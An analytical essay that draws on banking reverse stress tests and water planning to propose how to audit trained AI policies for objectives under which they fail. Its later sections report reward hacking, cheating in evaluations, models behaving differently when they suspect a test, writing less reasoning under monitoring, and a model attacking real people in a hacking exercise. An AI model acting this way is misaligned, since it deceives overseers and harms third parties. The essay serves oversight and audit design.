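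Measures of distance between objectives have a similar weakness, because which objective is closer can depend on how the auditor describes them. G is closer to failure than F when distance is the shift in the weight on speed from a best guess of 0.6. The auditor could also describe an objective by the ratio of speed to safety, which is 1.5 at the best guess. F then fails when the ratio falls by 0.75 and G only when it rises by 1.0, so F is closer to failure. Breuer describes the same problem for single economic scenarios and shows that limits based on relative entropy avoid it. For objectives, they avoid it only if the auditor starts from a defensible best guess.

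The Mahalanobis distance itself can't be used for objectives, because we have no data from which to estimate $\Sigma$. Banks have decades of figures on unemployment and house prices, but nobody has a record of true objectives. A survey could show how much residents and customers differ in the weights they state, but not how far the rewards that engineers write tend to be from what they want. Collecting past mistakes would help a little, but the collection would include only those that somebody noticed.

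### Substitutes for a historical record

Without such a record, an auditor can define the plausible set in several other ways, each of which makes mistakes in both directions.

| Rule for the plausible set | What it wrongly admits | What it wrongly shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds that people give for each part of the objective | Combinations of extremes that nobody holds | Considerations that nobody asked about |
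| A minimum correlation with the proxy reward | Absurd rewards for situations the reference policy never visits | The true objective, if the proxy reward was badly wrong |
| A minimum posterior probability | Objectives that fit only because the auditor misjudged how people choose | Anything to which the prior gave no probability |
| Endorsement by people whom the policy affects | Objectives that people support through misunderstanding or to gain an advantage | The interests of people who were absent or could not answer |

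The correlation rule is the easiest to apply because it needs no new information from people. It is least reliable when the engineer wrote a poor reward, which is when the audit matters most, because the plausible set is built around that reward. Posterior probability uses evidence better but depends on the prior.

Bounds and endorsement work best together. The auditor can easily search within bounds, and people can recognise any odd combinations of extremes that the search finds. Endorsement alone gives the auditor nothing to search, since people can only endorse objectives that somebody has shown them. All four rules can miss a consideration that nobody has mentioned, so the auditor should also ask people what is missing.

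### Before or after the search

Breuer and colleagues set the plausibility limit before they search. They argue that this guarantees the search will miss no harmful scenario within the limit, and that it excludes implausible scenarios, which would make the test less credible. RAND's analysts first look for conditions under which a policy fails, then ask the parties whether those conditions worry them.

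Breuer and Csiszár show that, under regularity conditions, looking for the worst loss within a given limit and looking for the most plausible way to reach a given loss lead to the same answer, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. In the two-factor example, the worst loss within a distance of 3 is €10.8 million, and the most plausible way to lose that much lies at a distance of 3.

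The case for waiting is that people can judge an example more easily than a number. Few people could say whether a limit of 4 or 5 is right for the franc loans, but a banker can say whether a much stronger franc is a serious possibility. *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) compares choosing a plausibility threshold to stating a tolerance for risk, and people may not know their tolerance until they see its consequences. Mokinski, too, discovered what was missing from the severity function only by looking at the scenario it produced.

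People who set the limit after seeing the result can choose one that suits them. The bank with the stronger borrowers would have an incentive to call anything beyond 4 far-fetched. A company whose courier fails at a weight of 0.43 could likewise claim that no reasonable person would go below 0.45. Setting the limit beforehand prevents this, though a company that suspects where its policy is weak can still argue for a narrow set.

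One safeguard is to report more than one failure. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) collects all the scenarios that exhaust a bank's capital and are nearly as plausible as the most plausible one, and notes that they can differ greatly. F fails after a modest shift of weight towards either safety or quietness, so a company that persuaded people to reject the first objective would still have to explain the failure under the second.

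The auditor can also split the decision about plausibility into two stages. Before the search, she fixes the scale, the failure threshold and the people who will judge, and sets bounds wide enough that nobody feels excluded. After the search, the judges decide whether someone could reasonably hold the witness objective. To keep the policy's failure from influencing them, she can mix the witness objective with objectives on which the policy passes and not tell them which is which.

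## Whether the results change decisions

People can agree that a witness objective is reasonable and still leave the trained policy unchanged. A search for failures is worth doing mainly if it changes someone's decision, and this is hard to establish. Participants may praise an exercise, or list what they would do in a crisis, without changing any plan.

### What banks would do in a crisis

In the 2026 exercise, the ECB also asked the banks how they would respond to the capital losses in their scenarios. Their answers included:

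| Planned response | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Strengthen computer systems and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% |
| Suspend dividends or cut other distributions | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Cut costs | 44% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

Where banks estimated the effects, these actions would recover a substantial part of the lost capital. Some banks gave no estimate.

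Several of the actions work well only if few banks take them. If 40% of the 110 banks, about 44, tried to sell assets in the same crisis, prices would fall, so a bank that assumes normal prices will overestimate how much capital it can recover. If half of the banks cut back on new business, borrowers who needed to renew their loans might default, which would add to the losses. The ECB found the actions reasonable for each bank alone, but in some cases too optimistic for a crisis that hits many banks.

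It also found actions with too little evidence behind them. Some banks expected to raise capital in a bad market or to sell loans at ambitious prices. Others planned to cancel payments to investors without understanding well how the investors would react. A few actions were outside the bank's approved internal framework, so the bank might never have reviewed them thoroughly.

The exercise has limited formal consequences. Each year the ECB reviews every bank it supervises and sets two amounts of capital on top of the general minimum: a legally binding Pillar 2 requirement, and Pillar 2 guidance, a further cushion that the ECB expects but does not legally require. Faults in a bank's test can count against it in the governance part of the review, which could raise its requirement, but the exercise does not affect the guidance.

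A bank can therefore face a penalty for a careless analysis, but it doesn't automatically face one for finding a weakness, so it has less reason to hide one. The drawback is that a bank with an excellent analysis faces no automatic penalty for leaving a serious weakness unfixed. The ECB plans to raise such weaknesses in its regular discussions with each bank.

All of this concerns what banks intend to do. There is little public evidence that a reverse stress test has changed a bank's business plan, although British firms have had to run such tests since 2010. Supervisors discuss the results with banks in private, so some plans may have changed without outsiders knowing.

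### Water plans that changed

Water planning offers clearer examples. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. Two years later, RAND ran the plan through 200 simulated futures. The agency had defined failure as a total cost at least 20% above its best estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 of the futures.

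Costs rose this much only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then tested a version of the plan with the same early investments and a review every five years, after which the agency would take further action if the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large. This version failed in only about 30 futures. The agency chose it and added more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years, which lowered the number of failures to 25.

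This is good evidence of a changed plan, though it comes from RAND's own account. Even without RAND's help, the agency might have revised a plan that ignored climate change. Nearly all of the improvement came from the five-year reviews, so it depends on the agency carrying them out and acting on them.

Lempert and colleagues' other example is weaker evidence. In 2007 the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this assumption and 16 others, and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but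 members of Congress could have had many other reasons for their votes.

The largest case is the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river began a study of its future. They used robust decision making to test the river's current management in 23,508 simulated futures. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

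The lower basin states were vulnerable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record already contained such conditions, so they were hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

The participants then assembled four packages of measures such as conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. One package favoured reliable supply and another the environment. The third contained every measure from these two packages, and the fourth only the measures that both included. In the simulations, a manager checked three signposts every year: the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, the manager started the next measure on the list.

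After the study, the states and the Bureau went ahead with developing the measures that carried the least regret, so the study influenced which projects moved forward. The signposts started projects automatically only in the simulations, and Evan Bloom, who extended the analysis in 2015, expected real managers to use them as grounds for a formal review. In his example, the basin would need an extra 2.1 million acre-feet a year, from new supply or savings, by 2030. If the signposts then pointed to a severe decline, the basin would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

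Signposts can take decades to become clear. Bloom describes a planner who in 2012 gives a 50% chance to a declining supply, 25% to a severe decline and 25% to all other outcomes. By 2040, after decades of low flows, the planner has ruled out the other outcomes but still can't be sure that the decline is severe. The measures in the four packages would probably be insufficient if the chance of a severe decline were about 30%, so a planner who waits for certainty could act too late.

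### Experiments on people who use scenarios

A case study can't show what an agency would have done without the analysis, so some researchers have run experiments. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and an uncertain future. Each participant used a version of a computer tool that gave either best-estimate probabilities or alternative scenarios, according to the Center for Climate Systems Research's project page of the same name.

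Both groups explored the options in similar ways but chose differently. People with the scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. How analysts present uncertainty can therefore change people's choices, but the new choices aren't necessarily better. If the forecasts are accurate, a strategy that also guards against unlikely disasters may give up some benefit for little reason.

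Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied professionals with real decisions to make in three workshops at American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments in highways, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The participants included company executives and government planners. Before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against each investment. The experts then spent the morning on a single scenario and the afternoon comparing results from all the scenarios, and answered the same questions again.

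At a state transport department, 55.1% of 343 judgments changed between the first and last questionnaires. At an ocean port, 69.5% of 285 changed. These figures include cases where an expert kept the same recommendation but became more or less confident. The net effect on recommendations was smaller. At the transport department, the number in favour of investing fell from 274 to 249. Average confidence at the port rose only from 0.811 to 0.814.

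The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came. Some experts would probably have answered differently the second time even without scenarios. But Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random, within each type of organisation, and found a pattern that ordinary inconsistency would not produce: opinions moved towards investments that did well in the expert's own scenario and away from those that did badly. After seeing several scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways to make an investment.

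This suggests that a single witness in an audit of objectives could sway people just because they have spent time thinking about it, which is another reason to mix it with objectives on which the trained policy passes.

Neither experiment shows whether people decided well. *Overcoming strategic persistence* comes closer, because players in its business simulation could succeed only by changing strategy. Analysing several scenarios helped them change by making them believe in a new strategy, although the benefit depended on how well they had done before.

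Other studies measure things less directly tied to decisions, such as decision-making style. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that people at four companies tended to become more intuitive after scenario planning. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* points out that a more intuitive style isn't clearly better or worse.

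Phadnis and colleagues call the evidence that scenario planning affects managers' thinking "almost nonexistent". They found only three earlier experiments, all with students, and two of these reached opposite conclusions about confidence. One field study had linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may be more likely to do it. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* also reports a shortage of research. It warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if the information is irrelevant, key people don't support the exercise, or the organisation isn't set up for it.

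### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failure is more likely to change a decision if it points to a remedy. Breuer and colleagues, whose method finds the worst scenario within a given distance of the expected one, also measure how much each risk factor contributes to the loss. They move one factor to its worst-case value, leave the others at their expected values, and divide the resulting loss by the total:

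$$\mathrm{LC}(i) = \frac{P(\mu) - P(\mu_1, \dots, x_i^*, \dots, \mu_n)}{P(\mu) - P(x^*)}.$$

Here $P$ is the bank's expected profit, $\mu$ is the expected scenario and $x^*$ is the worst scenario. In a made-up example of a bank with two risk factors, unemployment accounts for 81% of the worst loss and house prices for 19%, so the bank should deal with unemployment first.

The contributions are guaranteed to add up to 100% only if the factors don't interact. In the Swiss franc loans, they do interact. For the weaker borrowers and a distance limit of 4, the exchange rate contributes 65.3% of the loss, the franc interest rate 0.4% and economic growth 0.1%. The remaining third comes from combinations of factors. A higher interest rate does little harm by itself but much more when a strong franc has already made the debts larger. A manager who tested the factors one at a time would miss this part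 of the loss.

The exchange rate is clearly the factor to hedge. Breuer and colleagues report that currency options can almost eliminate the exchange rate's effect on the expected loss, but only at one level of interest rates, and the actual loss can still vary. The right hedge also depends on the plausibility limit, since a bank that searched only nearby scenarios would hedge against a weaker franc instead of a stronger one.

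The same calculation is simpler for objectives that are weighted sums. If $\phi_j(\pi)$ is the policy's score on consideration $j$ and $\pi'$ is the best rival, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, w) = \sum_j w_j\,\big[\phi_j(\pi') - \phi_j(\pi)\big],$$

and the parts always add up to the total. Suppose the witness for the fast courier, F, gives speed a weight of 0.35 and splits the rest equally between safety and quietness:

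| Consideration | Weight | Safe courier's score minus F's | Part of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.350 | −0.3 | −0.105 |
| Safety | 0.325 | 0.4 | 0.130 |
| Quietness | 0.325 | 0.8 | 0.260 |
| Total | 1.000 | | 0.285 |

Speed has the largest weight, but F's noise causes most of the regret. The company should therefore look first at how its training reward treats noise. It shouldn't simply train a new courier on the witness objective, because that courier might fail the customers who care most about speed, as the safe courier, G, does. The witness shows which consideration deserves more weight, but not how much more. The company could narrow down the weight by asking people, as Regan and Boutilier's program does.

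### Repairing a reward with feedback

Developers may be unable to write down what the reward is missing, even when they can see that the behaviour is wrong. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original proxy reward $\tilde r$ and learn a correction $g$ from people's preferences:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \tilde r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

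The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run it and a reference policy, and ask which run is better in each pair.
3. Fit a correction so that the corrected reward agrees with the answers.
4. Add the correction to the original reward and train again.

Many different corrections would fit the same answers, so the method is biased towards corrections that leave the reward unchanged on pairs the proxy reward already ranks correctly. On the other pairs, it is biased towards lowering the reward for the worse run rather than raising it for the better one, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high for some behaviour. Both biases weaken as evidence accumulates.

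Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks in which the proxy reward causes a known failure.

| Task | Fault in the proxy reward | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
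| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that others can't join |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered |

The tomato task shows why the reference policy matters. An earlier method asked people to compare only the trained policy's own runs, all of which headed for the sprinkler. It learned that passing more tomatoes on the way was better, so the policy kept going to the sprinkler and never explored the rest of the garden. The new method compared those runs with runs from a reference policy that watered a few tomatoes elsewhere, which showed that going to the sprinkler was a mistake.

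In all four tasks, the repaired reward produced a policy that beat the reference policy, and no competing method did better with the same amount of feedback. After two rounds, the new method was well ahead of every alternative on three tasks and level with the best on motorway traffic. A reference policy with random settings worked about as well as a good one, since it only had to provide a useful contrast.

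The main weakness of this evidence is that a program, not people, supplied the preferences. The program had access to the true objective and made some random errors. Each round needed 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that asking experts for that many would be prohibitively expensive. Performance in the tomato task fell when they made the simulated answers much noisier.

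In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so developers would have to audit it again after further training. The method can also stop correcting the reward too early, because once the trained policy reliably beats the reference policy, the comparisons give little reason for further changes, even if a much better policy exists. And the method needs a proxy reward that is at least partly right. When it started from a random one in the tomato task, it failed to reach near-optimal performance.

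An auditor could make the feedback more useful by choosing the witness's best rival as the reference policy. For the courier, people would compare F's runs with G's, which differ only in the behaviour that caused the failure. The 2025 study did not test this combination, but the method already relies on such contrasts.

### When a failed test changes nothing

Sceptics regard many stress tests as a ritual, and banks' tests before the 2008 crisis include good examples. According to Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Stress Testing by Financial Institutions* (2024), a guide for financial supervisors, some firms relied on the same routine tests while their business changed, and boards and senior managers often dismissed extreme scenarios as implausible. Even the supposedly severe scenarios typically produced losses no larger than a quarter's earnings.

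Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender to technology companies, is a worse case. Before it collapsed in March 2023, it had repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run on its deposits. Its managers responded by making the tests' assumptions less conservative, which hid some of the risk, instead of fixing the real weakness the tests had found.

Supervisors can make it harder for banks to ignore or adjust stress test results. Toronto Centre recommends asking what decisions the tests have led to, with examples, and what changed after the board last discussed them. It also suggests asking whether anyone adjusted the results or ran different tests before reporting to the board. Something similar happened at Silicon Valley Bank. If a bank's response is too weak, supervisors with the legal power can require it to hold more capital, strengthen its controls or change its business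 plan.

This answers the sceptics only where supervisors use those powers, and heavy penalties bring back the temptation to hide weaknesses. Agreeing on the response before the test avoids part of the problem. The Inland Empire agency's plan already included action if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, so its managers would not have to argue about it each time. Managers can still escape such a commitment by loosening the assumptions, so someone outside the organisation should have to approve any change to them.

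## What an audit of a trained AI policy would require

A company that agrees beforehand how it will respond to a failure has settled the last step of an audit. Before that, the auditor of an AI system has six others to complete, and language models complicate most of them. The full sequence is:

1. Fix the version of the model and the way people will use it.
2. Collect candidate objectives.
3. Decide which objectives count as plausible and how much regret counts as failure.
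4. Choose comparators, the rival policies that stand in for the best available one.
5. Search within a stated budget.
6. Confirm the witness objective on fresh data.
7. Oblige someone to respond.

### Fixing the trained policy

A trained policy includes a language model's instructions, tools, memory and safety filters as well as the model itself. All of these affect what the policy does, so the auditor has to record them along with the model version. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That rate describes the model without those safeguards, and it might have behaved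 differently with them.

A company that rents its model needs the developer to keep the version being audited unchanged until the audit ends. The company may also have to audit the model without seeing its code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks validate the models they buy, but notes that vendors may not reveal this information.

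Occupancy is also harder to measure. For a language model, the situation is the whole conversation so far, and hardly any conversation happens twice. The auditor can't count visits to each situation, but she can record a sample of $n$ conversations $x_i$, score each as a whole, and take the average:

$$\hat V(\pi, r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i).$$

She still needs to record the behaviour only once.

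### Objectives written in words

Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. An auditor can use these as candidate objectives, but people read the same sentence differently, and a model may do well under one reading and badly under another.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such trouble systematically. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. In other versions of each request, the user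 leaned towards one of the two values. This produced over 410,000 requests, from which the researchers selected a varied set of 300,000.

Twelve models from four developers answered each request. A language model wrote a scale for the request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed every answer on it. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the 12 scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

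Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification public at the time, with three AI judges voting on each answer. All five answers failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all fail, the specification may be at fault. For some requests, answering breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the instruction to assume good intentions.

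The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. For example, one parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected because it left out well-established theories.

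An auditor can write down these two readings as separate objectives and score the trained policy on both. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a later paper on language models' preferences, also describes such tests as useful because they show where a specification is too vague to settle a tradeoff. It adds that how models resolve the vague cases varies with context.

The 2025 study is a good source of candidate objectives, but a narrow one. Its values came from Claude's conversations, and language models wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers. It would miss any consideration that none of these models raises, just as Alice's reward left out lava. The auditor therefore has to ask customers, workers and others the system affects how they read the rules and what the rules leave out, because no developer's document can supply this information.

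### Setting the rule and the threshold

The auditor can set wide bounds on the objectives before the search and have a panel decide afterwards whether the objective it finds is plausible. When objectives are written in words, she also has to freeze the wording and the instructions to the judge, because a small edit could change which policies fail.

Security testers already have a procedure for stating failure criteria in advance. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) recommends listing what the system should achieve, defining the behaviour that would count as failure, running the tests, and reporting how often each failure recurs. In the paper's example, an assistant that sorts security alerts reads instructions planted by an attacker and downgrades a serious incident. The assistant has failed at its job even though nobody has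 broken into the system. The procedure would suit an audit of objectives well, but it assumes the organisation already knows which objectives matter.

The threshold should be stricter when nobody can undo the harm. It also depends on how long the agent works. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, write the probability of at least one harmful action in $T$ steps as

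$$1 - (1-h)^T,$$

where $h$ is the probability at each step. If $h$ is 0.1%, an agent that takes 500 steps has a 39% chance of doing harm at least once. A limit that looks strict for a single message can be very loose for a long task.

According to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers already calls for rigorous evaluations, methods that make it harder for a model to deceive its testers, and safety margins that allow for uncertainty. An auditor would need a similar margin for disagreement about objectives, but there is no accepted way to set one.

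### Substitutes for the best achievable behaviour

To compute regret exactly, the auditor would need the best available policy for each objective. With a language model, that could mean retraining it for every objective on the list, which few auditors could afford. She can instead choose a fixed set of comparators, $C$, and calculate

$$\mathrm{Reg}_C(\pi, r) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{\pi' \in C} V(\pi', r) - V(\pi, r)\Big).$$

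If the developer could deploy every policy in a set of comparators, the set gives only a lower bound on the trained policy's regret, because it may leave out a better policy. An auditor can therefore use the set to show that the trained policy fails, but not that it passes.

| Comparator | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, retrained on the witness objective | Comes closest to the true regret | May learn to game the new objective |
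| Same model with new instructions | Cheap, and ready to deploy | Instructions may not undo a habit from training |
| Best of several answers by the same model | Shows what the model can already do | Needs a reliable way to pick the best answer |
| Fixed set of other models | Works for every objective | The models may share the fault |
| Previous version, or human staff | People know how well it works | May set a low standard |

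Picking the best of several answers takes little computation and can show whether a model is capable of better answers than it usually gives. If 30% of a model's answers are good, at least one of five independent answers will be good 83% of the time. A low score on the objective would then reflect which answers the model tends to give rather than a lack of ability.

A fixed set of other models, such as the 12 in the 2025 study, is the most convenient comparison, but the models may share a fault. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of the Model Spec, which tells models to present any point of view. An auditor who adopted that reading and compared the five models only with each other would find no regret, because all of them fail equally. Models from different developers are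 less likely to share a fault, though similar training could still cause them to.

A comparator's score can also be too high if the comparator exploits the test, which makes the audited policy's regret look larger than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. The auditor therefore has to read the comparator's transcripts as carefully as the policy's.

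The sensible plan that uses the fewest resources is to search with other models and with the same model under new instructions. Retraining is worthwhile only for the witness objective, and only when the decision is important enough.

### The budget and the judge

Suppose the auditor has 50 objectives, the trained policy and five comparators, and she records 400 conversations for each policy. She needs 2,400 conversations and 120,000 scores. Adding another objective takes 2,400 more scores but no new conversations, so a search over objectives can take much less work than one over situations.

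She can't run an exact worst-case search over sentences, but she can break the objectives into separate considerations, such as accuracy and politeness, score each one, and search over the weights as in the courier example. A language model could also read the transcripts and propose objectives that nobody listed. This would find more real failures, but also more apparent ones that are accidents of the sample, so these objectives need the confirmation step most. She should fix the search budget in advance so that a company can't stop the search as soon as the results look good and a hostile auditor can't continue until they look bad.

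With this many scores, an AI judge has to do most of the scoring. Its errors can hide regret. Suppose it accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. A policy whose true share of good answers is $p$ then appears to have

$$0.9p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If 60% of the trained policy's answers and 80% of a comparator's are good, the judge accepts 62% and 76% of them, respectively. The measured regret is then 0.14 instead of the true 0.20, so the policy would pass a threshold of 0.15. If the judge also favors the trained policy's confident tone and accepts 40% of its bad answers, it accepts 70% of the policy's answers overall, and the measured regret falls to 0.06.

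The auditor can correct for both problems if people label a sample of answers from each policy, because she can then estimate the judge's error rates for each policy separately. Using one error rate for all policies would not correct for the second problem. Where a program can check the answer exactly, she should use the program instead of a judge.

### Models that recognise a test

Fresh data protect against a witness that the search found by luck, but they don't help if the model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test,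 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% doesn't show how far test results are wrong. Anthropic's own figures come closer to showing this. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal state, and in 43% of audit transcripts they found signs that Mythos 5.2's belief that it was in a test had affected a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

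In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An auditor who allowed a cheating rate of up to 10% would pass Fable 5.2 with the line and fail it without. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the effect is large enough that every audit should check for it.

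The model's written reasoning may not reveal the problem. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports, while the previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost none of this awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

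Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 attacked real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the exercise and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. That is sensible, since the model was wrong about this in the original exercise.

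A search over objectives has an advantage here because it doesn't need a situation that might make the model suspect a test. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models could not reliably tell ordinary tasks in the simulation from records of real use, but they could still tell tests of misalignment from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves were recognizable as tests. An auditor of objectives can use ordinary tasks, or records of everyday use, and change only the scoring.

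Ordinary usage records contain few rare situations, so an auditor who relied on them could miss dangers that appear only in those situations. A new model has no usage records. Before its release, the auditor can run ordinary tasks in a realistic simulation, repeat some of them with a line announcing a test, and report any difference in the model's behavior. She will still need artificial situations to test for rare dangers. AISI calls for better ways to search for failures while keeping tests realistic, so the methods for this part of the audit remain unfinished.

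### Who should run the audit

Bank supervisors ask for "effective challenge" of the models that banks rely on. US guidance from 2011, as Nagaraj and Lee summarise it, defined this as criticism by informed people who are competent enough to spot a model's faults, have an incentive to look for them and have enough influence to get them fixed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced it in April 2026. Under the new definition, the people challenging a model should have expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to bring about changes.

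Independence is a weaker condition than incentive. An outside firm may have no ties to the team that built a model and still want the developer to hire it again. For an audit of objectives, it is hard to find anyone who has everything the two definitions ask for:

- The developer's staff have the expertise and the best access to the model, but little incentive to find an objective that embarrasses their employer.
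- A public body such as AISI has expertise and independence, but it has tested Claude models in collaboration with Anthropic, and Anthropic decides what to change.
- The people whom the system affects have the strongest incentive, but usually no access to the model and little influence over it.

The work can be divided accordingly. Affected people propose objectives and judge the witness, an outside auditor runs the search, and a named executive at the company has to respond. The added complexity is justified because no later event will show whose objective was right, so it matters who chose the list. It matters much less for a model that predicts loan losses, because the actual losses will eventually show whether the validators were right. For such a model, the Federal Reserve's position is reasonable that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour and not on where the validators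 sit in the organisation.

The audited model should not be part of the audit team either. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems that tested them, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity for sabotage. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent. For the same reason, the judge that scores the conversations should come from a different developer.

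The April guidance for banks excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and it is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, plans to ask for information about banks' use of such systems, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). For now, banks have to work out suitable controls from their general risk practices.

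Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, argue that AI agents need reverse stress tests even more than banks do. An analyst can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, partly because attackers adapt to defences. Banks can also hold capital to cover loan losses, but no reserve can undo the release of someone's medical records, so Nagaraj and Lee conclude that prevention is the only protection against irreversible harm.

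They are also concerned that many agents run on the same model. A fault in that model affects all of them at once, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank has a related worry about trading and plans to test whether AI agents would herd and amplify a selloff. If an audit finds a witness objective for one company's agent, other companies that use the same model should test their own agents on that objective.

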